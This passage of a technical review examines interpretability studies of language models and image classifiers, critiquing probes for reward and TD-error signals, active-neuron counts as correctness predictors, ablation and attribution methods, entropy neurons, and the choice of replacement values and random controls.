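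These are very large effects for 1% of a layer. However, Xu and colleagues warn that the selected coordinates may overlap with unusually large ones. In many transformers, a few residual-stream coordinates have values far larger than the rest. Suppose 36 of 3,584 coordinates have a magnitude of 20 and the others have a magnitude of 1. Zeroing 36 random coordinates typically removes about 1% of the vector's squared length, but zeroing the 36 large ones removes 80%. The later layers would then receive a vector unlike any they received in training, and the model would probably fail regardless of what those coordinates represented.

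Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. If the ranking merely favoured large coordinates, the probe for the next token, which had the same design, should have picked many of the same ones. The two selections overlapped by 0.7%, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Xu and colleagues also tested four known kinds of outlier in layer 2. The most damaging were "rogue dimensions", coordinates that dominate measures of similarity between vectors. They lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 9.4 points, while the value coordinates lowered it by 38.2.

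Still, magnitude probably matters somewhat. Wanda takes it into account, and zeroing the coordinates it selected in layer 3 lowered the model's performance by 27 points. The description of the outlier tests omits how many coordinates each one zeroed, and some kinds of outlier involve only a handful. A preference for large coordinates would also explain why the probe's selections are stable across related models, because further training seldom moves large coordinates. A more convincing control would zero random coordinates with the same typical magnitudes as the selected ones. Replacing the coordinates with their averages instead of zero would also help.

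The other argument for a special role is that the damage was selective. In layer 2, zeroing the value coordinates lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8% and on ARC, a set of science questions, from 82.2% to 66.2%. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions changed much less, rising 3.6 points on one and falling 3.0 on the other. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the coordinates are specific to reward.

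But reasoning problems usually need much longer answers than factual questions, and small disruptions accumulate. If the intervention caused a fatal mistake at one token in a thousand, it would ruin 39% of 500-token answers but only 1% of ten-token answers. Comparing tasks with answers of similar length would distinguish between these explanations. Even then, a coordinate that holds an intermediate result could be essential for mathematics and predict success without representing the chance of success.

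Xu and colleagues call these experiments "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence", although they claim causal evidence in their abstract without this caution. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but do not report its results.

### From value to changes in value

For the dopamine probe, Xu and colleagues divided each response into paragraphs. At every paragraph break, they had the model complete the response several times and used the share of correct answers as the value. They then trained a small network to predict each paragraph's TD error from the average activations over its tokens. They trained and tested the network only on paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. Both paragraphs in the example above would qualify, but one that raised the value from 0.4 to 0.6 would not.

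A threshold is reasonable because the estimated values are noisy. If the true value stays at 0.5 and each estimate uses 16 completions, two estimates will still differ by more than 0.3 about one time in nine. A lower threshold would include more of these false changes. But testing only on large changes also makes the task easier, because it excludes the many paragraphs that barely change the value.

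Even with this threshold, the Spearman correlation between predicted and estimated TD errors averaged only 0.28 over the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, and with a threshold of 0.1 it was 0.15. The correlation changed little when Xu and colleagues removed most of the coordinates, so a small set of them contains about as much of this weak signal as the whole layer.

They also looked at a single coordinate, number 1517 in layer 5. Its activation peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when the model made a mistake. This is the study's most direct comparison of activation and performance within a response, but it covers only four example responses, so it is unclear how closely the coordinate follows the TD error in general. In another experiment, they zeroed the top 20% of value coordinates in earlier layers, and the peaks and dips of coordinate 1517 moved. Zeroing a random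 20% had little effect. Since zeroing 1% of a single layer can nearly destroy a model's ability to do mathematics, zeroing the top 20% probably disrupted much more than a value signal.

The probe also had a practical use. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates for the next paragraph, and the search kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500 was:

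| How the search chose among candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 66.1% |
| Highest average log probability | 64.2% |
| The model's own probability that the candidate was right | 67.3% |
| Dopamine probe | 72.3% |

The gain over random choice was 2.3 points in one model and about 8 in each of the other two. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, raising its accuracy from 90.7% with random choice to 94.4%. Some of the differences on MATH500 may be noise, because random choice should perform about as well as ordinary sampling, yet it beat greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) by nearly 8 points in two of the models. Xu and colleagues used the layer that worked best, which may also have inflated the gain.

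The search is still good evidence that the probe extracts something useful. It compares continuations of the same text, so question difficulty can't explain its choices. It is weaker evidence about dopamine neurons, because it uses the output of a trained probe, which might respond to phrases such as "wait, that's wrong" in the paragraph it judges. A predictor trained on the paragraph's text would test this.

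### Errors in a game described in the prompt

An earlier study, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025), found features that resemble TD errors. Llama 3 70B played a simple game through text. The model first chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange, and then chose again to receive points. It played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, with its earlier choices and their results in the prompt. The choices in the first seven rounds were random.

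Demircan and colleagues compared the model's play with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of how many points each action will eventually bring. After every action, it computes

TD error = points received + γ × (estimate for the best next action) − (estimate for the action just taken)

Suppose the algorithm expects 2 points from going left. The move brings no points but leads to the orange, where the algorithm expects 5 from the best action. With γ at 0.9, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so going left was better than expected. The algorithm then raises its estimate for that move by a fraction of the error. Q-learning described the model's choices better than a version that considered only immediate points.

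The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 layers and correlated every feature with the algorithm's temporal-difference (TD) errors. The best match, a feature in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58. This is the largest of many correlations, so it probably overstates the strength of the relationship. But the feature's activation also jumped, as the TD error did, when the researchers changed the game's rules partway through a run.

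They then set this one feature to zero before each choice. The model won fewer points, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. As a control, they zeroed the feature in the same layer that was least correlated with the TD error, which did not have this effect. The control shows that the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations did not cause the damage alone. However, a feature with almost no correlation may also be almost never active, in which case zeroing it would have little effect. A feature that was equally active but unrelated to the TD error would have been a better comparison.

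The results were similar on a second task, in which the model read the moves of Q-learning agents on a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. Four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agents' TD errors, mattered to these predictions, while the control features hardly did.

This is stronger causal evidence than exists for the dopamine coordinates, but it concerns a different quantity. The TD errors are about points described in the prompt, which also shows whether a move succeeded. A model solving a mathematics problem gets no such feedback while it writes.

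### Prediction error and changes in the input

A signal that looks like prediction error can also come from changes in the input. In *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, Gupta and Tabas (2026) examined this using small recurrent networks, which carry one vector of activations, called the state, from each time step to the next. They trained the networks to recover the notes of Bach's music from noisy versions, without requiring them to predict the next notes. They then froze each network and trained a linear readout to predict the next notes from its state.

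They measured prediction error as the squared difference between the actual notes and this readout's prediction, and compared it with the size of the state update, which is how much the activations changed when the new notes arrived. The correlation over time was 0.85 for a 64-unit network on one piece.

Much of this correlation could arise without any prediction. When many notes change at once, the network's state has to change a lot, and the new notes are also harder to predict. If the amount of change in the notes correlated at 0.9 with both the state change and the prediction error, controlling for it would reduce a correlation of 0.85 between those two to a partial correlation of 0.21. Gupta and Tabas made this adjustment for all 140 test pieces. For the 64-unit networks, the average partial correlation peaked at 0.29, at a moderate level of noise, and was below 0.1 when the noise was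 strong.

Some of the relationship therefore remained. Gupta and Tabas also trained a linear readout to recover the prediction error from the state. At moderate noise levels, this readout did better than readouts that used only the current and previous inputs. So a network can develop a prediction error signal without being trained to predict. The study's correlations use the update of the whole state, though, and it does not identify single units that carry the signal.

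The same confounder could affect searches for TD errors in language models. A paragraph that changes the chance of success often also changes the subject, for example by starting a new calculation. Many coordinates would respond to the change of subject. A researcher could measure how much the text changes between paragraphs and adjust for it, as Gupta and Tabas did for the notes.

### Counting active neurons

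A simpler approach is to count how many different neurons are active while the model writes. The Model Utility Index, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the share of a model's neurons that become active at least once on a set of tasks. On this view, a model that gets the same score with a smaller share of its neurons has more spare capacity. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) applies the index to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. In that paper, a neuron counts as active if its contribution to any token of the response is in the top 1% for its layer.

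The index describes a model's performance on a whole set of tasks, so it can't identify which answers are wrong. It also depends on the tasks themselves. A hundred similar sums will probably activate fewer neurons than a hundred questions on different subjects, even if the model does equally well on both.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, adapted this way of counting to single responses. They score an MLP neuron by how strongly it promotes the token the model wrote. To get the score, they multiply the output of the neuron's gate by the match between the neuron's output weights and the vector for that token. As printed, the formula omits the other factor in a gated neuron's activation, which can reverse the sign of the real contribution. At each token, the 500 highest-scoring neurons count as active.

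The number of active neurons per token is thus fixed in advance. The number of different neurons that appear over the whole response varies, and a low count means the same ones kept activating. If each token's 500 neurons were a random draw from a pool of 10,000, ten tokens would activate about 4,000 different neurons and twenty tokens about 6,400. With a pool of 20,000, the counts would be about 4,500 and 7,900. The count is therefore higher for longer responses and for more varied ones.

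On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B-Think activated far fewer distinct neurons when it answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore sampled 64 responses to each question and selected the one with the fewest active neurons, a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

They also tested Neuron Agreement Decoding, which selects a response whose active neurons resemble those of other responses. The similarity of two responses is the overlap between their sets of active neurons (the shared neurons as a fraction of all those in either set). The nearest-neighbour version adds up each response's highest similarities and picks the response with the largest total. (Chen, Wang and colleagues use the name for the fewest-neurons rule as well.) These are the accuracies for Qwen3-4B-Think:

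| Test | Average of 64 responses | Majority vote | Fewest active neurons | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 74.6% | 86.7% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 66.3% | 68.2% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| HumanEval (code) | 96.0% | not applicable | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 61.9% | not applicable | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| MBPP (code) | 84.6% | not applicable | 83.8% | 86.0% |

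Choosing the response with the fewest active neurons raised accuracy on AIME by more than 10 points but lowered it on HumanEval by 3.3 points. The two AIME contests have 60 problems in total, so the gain is about six problems. The number of problems solved by choosing responses at random has a standard deviation of at most 3.4, so the gain is at least 1.8 standard deviations. By the same calculation, the loss on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, is at least 2.1 standard deviations, so neither change is likely to be pure luck.

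The other two models followed the same pattern. In all six comparisons on mathematics and science, the response with the fewest active neurons was right more often than the average response. On code, this was true in only two of nine comparisons. The responses compared always answer the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the success on mathematics.

The nearest-neighbour version did better on code, but it beat the average in only five of nine comparisons, despite the abstract's claim of consistent gains. Its results on AIME were at or below those of majority voting in all three models. The similarity to voting is not surprising, because the scores depend on the tokens the model wrote, so responses that reach the same answer in similar words tend to have similar active neurons.

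### Length and changes of strategy

One possible explanation for the result on AIME is response length. Wrong answers to mathematics problems are often longer because the model makes repeated attempts, and more neurons activate over a longer response. Picking the shortest of the 64 responses might therefore have worked equally well, without access to activations. Chen, Wang and colleagues do not include this comparison.

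Another of their tests fits this explanation. They limited how many of the highest scores could count over the whole response, which stops the count from growing freely with length. Right and wrong answers were harder to tell apart under a tight limit of 2,000 than with no limit. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the limit discards useful detail, but it may also have removed part of the effect of length.

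Length can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose when they selected one of the 64 responses after only 32 tokens, while all were still the same length. The model then finished only the selected response. Accuracy on AIME was 80.0% for Qwen3-4B-Think, compared with the average of 74.6%, and the other two models gained 6.1 and 10.0 points. Each gain amounts to only a few problems, but together they come to about 13 out of 180, at least two standard deviations above random choice. The reported token saving of about 98% is less informative, because any method that keeps one of 64 responses after 32 tokens would save about as much.

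Chen, Wang and colleagues report that right responses had activated fewer neurons than wrong ones by the same point in the text. They favor strategy switching as the explanation, because wrong responses repeatedly moved from one approach to another, which would bring new neurons into use. This is plausible for long responses, but it can hardly explain the result after 32 tokens, when a model has usually only begun to restate the problem. An unusual opening may be an early sign of trouble, or the model may already be less certain. The number of activated neurons does rise with the entropy of the model's predictions, which is consistent with the second possibility.

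Switching could also explain some of the difference between mathematics and code. A mathematics problem has one answer, so abandoned attempts are mostly wasted effort. A good program may need to handle many special cases, and the response with the fewest active neurons may leave some out. Chen, Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that code draws on a wider range of knowledge. But the results on code are not very stable. With selection after 32 tokens, the fewest-neurons rule scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, well above the average in this experiment, which was 58.7% instead of 61.9%.

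A researcher could separate the effect of length from that of switching approaches by comparing responses of equal length to the same question and counting the changes of approach in each. If the number of active neurons still predicted correctness after adjusting for these changes, the activations would contain information about correctness that is hard to see in the text.

A later check covers a much wider range of subjects but has weaker controls. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs*, counted active neurons on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. They sorted the questions into ten groups, from fewest active neurons to most, and accuracy fell by 1.65 percentage points per group, or about 15 points from the first group to the last. They do not name the model or report any adjustment for answer length. They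 also compare different questions, so the pattern may arise because hard questions lead to longer or more varied answers, which activate more neurons.

Their significance test does not show how strong the relationship is. They put the right and wrong answers into 50 bins each, and comparing the two sets gave a t-value of −3.57. If each bin held questions with similar counts, that t-value would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.69. If they filled the bins at random, with about 120 questions in each, averaging would have hidden most of the variation, and the AUROC for single questions would be about 0.52.

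Chen, Chen and colleagues used the count to choose which questions a person should answer as worked examples for the model, assuming that questions with high counts are hard for the model. In their tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, average performance was best when the count was given no weight. With an 8-billion-parameter model, results were best when the count and the variety of the examples were given equal weight.

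## Measuring a unit's effect on the loss

A neuron whose activity correlates with errors may cause them, prevent some of them, or have no effect on them. Ablating the neuron and measuring the change in loss can distinguish these cases.

### The ablation effect

A unit's ablation effect on one item is

ablation effect = loss after replacement − loss before replacement

If the loss is 2.0 normally and 2.5 with the unit set to zero, the effect is +0.5, so the unit was lowering the loss. A negative effect means the unit was raising it.

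A unit's effects on different items can cancel out when averaged. A unit that lowers the loss by 1.0 on half the items and raises it by 1.0 on the rest has an average effect of zero, even though it matters on every item. Some studies therefore average the absolute value of the effect, which measures how much a unit matters but not whether it helps. Reporting both averages is best.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each unit they studied in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded the change in loss and correctness on every test image. For each unit, they ranked the images by activation. On average, the top 0.2% of images accounted for 1.5% of a unit's total absolute effect, the top 10% for 31% and the top half for 77%. Units therefore tend to have larger effects on images that activate them strongly, but a score based only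 on the highest activations, like Mu and Andreas's for their image model, leaves out most of a unit's effect.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Ablating 350,000 neurons one at a time takes 350,000 extra runs for each item. A cheaper method uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as an activation increases slightly. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every unit at once. The first-order estimate of the ablation effect is

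estimated effect = (replacement value − current activation) × gradient

For an activation of 2, a replacement value of 0 and a gradient of −0.25, the estimate is +0.5.

A first-order estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the replacement value. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the right answer's lead in logits equals one unit's activation. At an activation of 4, the right answer has a probability of 0.982 and the loss is 0.018. The model is almost certain, so small changes in the activation barely affect the loss, and the gradient is only −0.018. The estimated effect of setting the unit to zero is therefore 0.07. But at zero the two answers would tie and the loss would be 0.693, so the true effect is 0.675. First-order estimates can greatly underestimate the effect of a unit that a model relies on when it is confident.

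Integrated gradients correct this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the replacement value and the current activation. In the example, ten evenly spaced points from 0.4 to 4 give an estimate of 0.58, which approaches 0.675 as the number of points increases. This is pointless for a single unit, because one ablation gives the exact answer. The method is useful when a researcher moves many units together between these values and wants to divide their joint effect among them.

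Even exact ablations can understate the importance of units that carry the same information. Suppose the loss is 1.0 if at least one of two such units is intact and 3.0 if both are missing. Removing either unit alone has no effect, so both look useless. Neuron Shapley corrects this error by removing units in every possible order and averaging each unit's effect at the moment of its removal. In the example, the first unit removed has an effect of 0 and the second an effect of 2.0, so each gets a score of 1.0. The scores add up to 2.0, the effect of removing both units. Ten units have 3.6 million possible orders, so researchers have to work with a sample of them.

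### Attribution to neurons in language models

Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients with a newer method, RelP, in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP also multiplies the change in activation by a gradient, but takes the gradient from a simplified version of the model in which attention patterns, gates and the scale of each normalization step stay fixed at their current values. This makes the computation closer to linear. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their integrated gradients. They applied both methods to the difference in logits between two verb forms instead of the loss, but the same calculation works for the loss.

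RelP picked out the roughly 200 neurons sufficient for the subject-verb test. When Arora and colleagues set only those neurons to their averages, the model's preference for the right verb form almost disappeared. This is better evidence for localization than sufficiency alone, because the remaining neurons could not make up for the missing ones, at least on this test.

They also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. From 257 neurons with high attribution, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, at least one factor changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another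 state.

A single neuron could also have a large effect. Scaling one neuron from the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This neuron was chosen because it had the highest attribution in its group, so its effect is not typical of neurons in general.

### When a unit is active on hard inputs

In an invented example, a unit fires only on the hardest 20% of inputs. Setting it to zero has these effects:

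| Inputs | Share | Loss with the unit | Loss without it | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest (unit active) | 20% | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Others (unit inactive) | 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| All | 100% | 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.2 |

The unit's activation correlates with high loss, but the unit lowers the loss. An engineer who deleted it because it seemed likely to cause errors would raise the average loss from 1.4 to 1.6.

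Without the unit, the hard inputs would have a loss 3.0 higher than the others. The unit reduces this difference by 1.0, so the recorded difference is 2.0. The correlation would be the same if the difference were 1.5 without the unit and the unit increased it by 0.5.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in real language models affect the loss in a way that their correlation with it would not reveal. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", which change a model's confidence but have little effect on which token it ranks highest.

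Entropy neurons act through the final layer normalization, which subtracts the residual stream vector's average and divides the result by its standard deviation before the last matrix turns it into logits. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates, the last matrix maps about a dozen directions to almost zero. Entropy neurons are in the final MLP, have unusually large output weights and write almost entirely in those directions. Their output therefore adds hardly anything to the logits directly, but it increases the vector's standard deviation, so the normalization divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

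Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and an entropy neuron halves them. The loss then depends on which token comes next in the text:

| Logit of the actual next token | Loss before | Loss after halving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 4.14 | 2.41 |

Halving the logits does not change the ranking of the tokens. It raises the loss a little when the top-ranked token is correct and lowers it a lot when that token is wrong. If the next token were always either the first-ranked or the third-ranked, halving the logits would lower the average loss as long as the third-ranked token came up more than about 13% of the time.

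To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activations and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the divisor in the final normalization held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two measurements were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the effect was considerably smaller with the divisor fixed, and in some cases it almost disappeared. About 80% of the effect of entropy neurons went through the normalization in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models.

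These figures use the absolute change in loss, so they don't show whether the neurons lower the loss on average. Stolfo and colleagues infer from the size of the neurons' weights that the neurons are useful, because training penalizes large weights and would tend to shrink any that had no benefit.

They also checked whether single neurons raised or lowered the loss. Whenever the activation of neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small was above its average, they lowered it to that average. The loss fell slightly on tokens that the model had predicted correctly, and rose where the model had confidently predicted something else. In one example, a web page misspells "mesotherapy" as "Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", the model confidently predicted "otherapy", and the neuron became active and limited the loss.

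The neuron is also active in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, the model's loss and entropy fell sharply while the neuron's activation rose. Limiting the neuron to its earlier average lowered the entropy by up to 70%. In natural text with short repeated phrases, it lowered the entropy by up to 20%.

This neuron slightly raises the loss on tokens that the model gets right. But in such text it is most active where the loss is low, so a researcher looking only at correlations might label it a sign of success. This is the reverse of the hypothetical unit that fires on hard inputs and lowers the loss there.

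Entropy neurons are also easy to miss with attribution. A common shortcut is to multiply a neuron's output weights by the model's last matrix to see which tokens the neuron promotes, but for an entropy neuron the result is close to zero. RelP should also tend to miss these neurons, because it holds the normalization scale fixed. The ordinary gradient of the loss includes a neuron's effect on that scale.

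### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move a model's output towards or away from the token frequencies in its training text. They worked mainly with Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so they could count these frequencies. When this model is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble the token frequencies. The entropy of its predictions had a correlation of −0.63 with their distance from these frequencies.

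A neuron can move the output in this way by adding to each token's logit an amount proportional to the logarithm of the token's frequency. To find such neurons, they again set each neuron in the last layer to its average, then compared the result with and without restoring the part of the logits that depends on frequency. For five selected neurons, restoring that part made the effect on the loss much smaller, so a good deal of their influence comes from changing it.

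One of them, neuron 417, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the output closer to the real token frequencies, because the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies. In ordinary text, the neuron makes the model less confident and raises the loss on correct predictions.

In repeated text, the same neuron had the opposite effect. Limiting its activation made the model less confident, and the loss tended to rise on tokens the model had predicted well and fall on those it had predicted badly. The effect of ablating a unit may therefore have opposite signs on different kinds of text.

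### Later work on entropy neurons

If entropy neurons act through normalization, they should lose most of their influence in a model without it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 that work without layer normalization, which makes it possible to check this. The paper reports that ablating three entropy neurons substantially changed the loss of the original models, and that in GPT-2 Medium it changed the entropy far more than the loss.

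The paper also tested whether the models without normalization are overconfident because they lose these neurons. It ablated the three neurons in a version of GPT-2 Small that had the same extra training but kept its normalization. This brought the version's entropy to about 2.785, matching the model without normalization, but their losses still differed by 0.06, or 2%. Entropy neurons therefore explain the difference in average confidence but not all of the difference in loss.

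*INTRYGUE* (2026) tested entropy neurons while models answered questions about a passage. Setting the 30 strongest to their average activations consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while doing the same to 50 random neurons from the same layer changed almost nothing. The larger number of neurons in the control strengthens the comparison, but entropy neurons have unusually large output weights by definition, so random neurons would be expected to have less effect. The experiment measured confidence, so it doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse.

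*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied questions where the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Ablating the entropy neurons made models more likely to follow the prompt. In Phi-1.5, the overall amount of switching between sources was in the top 1% of results from 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. The scores for shifts towards the prompt were small, from 2% in Pythia 1.4B to 6.2% in Llama 3 8B. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor can't change which token is most probable, so if the models always chose that token, these shifts must come from some other effect of the neurons.

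Chat training often changes how confident a model is, and entropy neurons are an obvious possible cause. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified ten of them in the last layer of base models and their post-trained versions by selecting neurons with large output weights that affect all logits nearly equally. The lists overlapped heavily and the weights were very similar, so the paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. Comparing only the weights doesn't establish this, because a neuron with the same output weights could still be more active after chat training.

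### Do units with strong associations matter more?

Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether removing units with strong associations also affects the model's performance. Most of this work used image classifiers and measured class selectivity, which is how strongly a unit prefers one class of image. As in the work on skill neurons, this is an association with the label rather than with the model's errors, but the same question applies to both.

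Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity as

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its average on all other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set units to zero one at a time and compared selectivity with the change in test loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10 photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Two of the researchers explained the result for a general audience in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018). A "cat neuron", they wrote, is no more important than a neuron whose activity makes no obvious sense.

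*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, if removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 30 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 points. The paper confirmed that removing single units does little damage to overall accuracy, but found that a unit's selectivity predicted the damage to particular classes reasonably well.

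"Reasonably good" may be generous. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop on any class was only about 0.22 in size. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, while many others were unimportant. (The largest of many drops is partly luck, which would weaken the correlation.)

Redundancy is another problem, because removing one of several similar units may have no effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that removing units in groups had made selectivity look more beneficial than removing them one at a time. They also note that ablation tests only whether a trained network uses its selective units, not whether it needed to develop them, so they trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable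 interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need selective units, and developing them sometimes made performance worse.

In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) compared three measures in small networks that classified digits, Japanese characters or clothes: how active a unit was, how selective it was, and how much accuracy changed when they removed it. The measures picked out different groups of units, and the researchers concluded that none of the three was enough to establish a unit's importance. Removing certain units even improved accuracy on one class of clothing.

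The damage could also be very uneven across classes. When Meyes and colleagues removed half the units in the first layer of the network for Japanese characters, accuracy fell by 30.9 points on one class and 0.4 on another. Classes that were harder for the intact network seemed to lose more accuracy (correlation 0.60), but with only ten classes this could be chance (p = 0.07).

### Probes and ablation on the same units

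The most direct comparison of prediction and effect is in *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022). They used four well-known image classifiers and, for each class of image, sorted a layer's units into 16 equal groups by how much more active each unit was on that class than on others and by its average activation on all images. They trained a linear probe on each group to recognize the class. They also set each group to zero and counted how many places the right class fell in the network's ranking.

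The probes did best with units that were either much more or much less active on the class than on other images. Removing the units that were less active on the class did not affect how well the network recognized it. Removing units that were both selective for the class and highly active overall did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, removing these units lowered the rank of "bookcase" by almost 300 places on images of bookcases. For "junco", a kind of bird, removing a group never lowered the rank by more than 60 places in any layer. In two of the four networks, some other groups also mattered.

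Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes often identify units with little effect on performance. This is true of their experiment, but setting units to zero favours that result. The first-order formula multiplies the gradient by the change in activation. Setting a unit to zero barely changes its activation on images of bookcases if it is already nearly silent on them, so removing it can't have much effect there. Its silence may still matter, because high activity in that unit might lower the network's score for "bookcase". Setting the unit to its average over all images would test this. Zeroing tends to have a larger effect on highly active units because it changes their activation more.

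A neuron whose activation falls close to zero before mistakes can be an excellent predictor of error, but setting it to zero will do little on the items the model gets wrong. A more informative test would be to raise the activation to its usual level on those items and see whether the loss falls.

### What to put in the unit's place

The result can depend heavily on the replacement value. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 on some item and an average of 3, and the gradient is −0.5 throughout. Replacing the activation with zero changes the loss by (0 − 2) × (−0.5) = +1.0, so the unit seems to help. Replacing it with the average changes the loss by (3 − 2) × (−0.5) = −0.5, so the unit seems to do harm. Both results are correct, because on this item an activation of 2 gives a lower loss than 0 does, and an activation of 3 would give a lower loss than 2 does.

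Zero is a natural replacement value for a neuron that is usually off, but it is an unusual activation for a unit that is rarely near zero.

The average avoids this problem for many units and keeps whatever constant contribution the unit makes, but it is not always a typical value either. A unit that is 0 on half the items and 10 on the rest has an average of 5, which never occurs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly points out that the average of a model's activations for high and low stated confidence does not represent medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not produce "mediocre".

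Resampling replaces the unit's value with its value on another, randomly chosen input. Every replacement is a value that the unit actually takes, but it may carry false information about the current input. For example, if the unit represents the language of the text, the model may receive the value for French while processing German text. Researchers usually repeat this with many inputs and average the effects.

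Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared these methods, along with a "peak" method that uses each unit's most common value. Their units were coordinates of attention-head outputs. In Mistral 7B, replacing a random half of these units had the following effects on next-token prediction:

| Replacement | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 1.89 |
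| Most common value | 51.3% | 2.35 |
| Average | 49.7% | 2.43 |
| Zero | 48.0% | 2.49 |
| Value from random characters | 27.0% | 4.52 |
| Value from random tokens | 26.1% | 4.71 |
| Value from generated text | 17.9% | 5.88 |

All three fixed values remove everything the unit contributes about the particular input, so the differences between them reflect how disruptive the replacement itself is. Pochinkov and colleagues sensibly prefer the least disruptive one. Resampling looks much worse, partly because it puts false information into thousands of units at once and partly because most of their source texts were nothing like normal input. The results are therefore weak evidence about resampling one unit from a similar question.

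No single replacement value is best for every network. The most common value did best in Mistral, but in a vision transformer the three fixed values made no significant difference. Morcos and colleagues found that the average did more damage than zero in their image classifiers, and they used zero throughout. If a unit's effect changes sign or nearly disappears under a second reasonable replacement, any claim that the unit causes or prevents errors needs to specify which replacement was used.

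### Matched random controls

Replacing almost any group of units changes the loss somewhat, so researchers compare the selected units with random ones. The comparison is fair only if both replacements move the residual stream by similar amounts. Suppose replacing a selected neuron changes its activation by 2, and its output weights have a length of 10. This moves the residual stream by 20. If a random neuron's activation changes by 0.5 and its output weights have a length of 2, the residual stream moves by 1. The selected neuron would probably have the larger effect on the loss even if what it represents were unrelated to the task.

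Random control units should therefore match the selected units in number, layer, activation frequency, typical change in activation and output weight norm. Matching only number and layer, as in the removal of value coordinates, is not enough.

One random set of neurons is not enough for comparison, because results vary between sets. The 100 random sets in *Context Copying Modulation* give a distribution to compare the selected neurons' result against, much like the shuffles in a permutation test.

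### Compensation by other components

A unit may have a small ablation effect because another part of the network compensates for its removal. This can happen in two ways, which need different tests.

Other units may carry the same information as the one being tested. Morcos and colleagues saw signs of this in networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step. Even networks that had memorized random labels lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units exceeded the dropout share, and then their accuracy fell quickly. These networks had apparently learned only enough redundancy to withstand dropout. Testing their units one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. Removing units in growing groups reveals the redundancy, and Neuron Shapley divides the joint effect among the redundant units.

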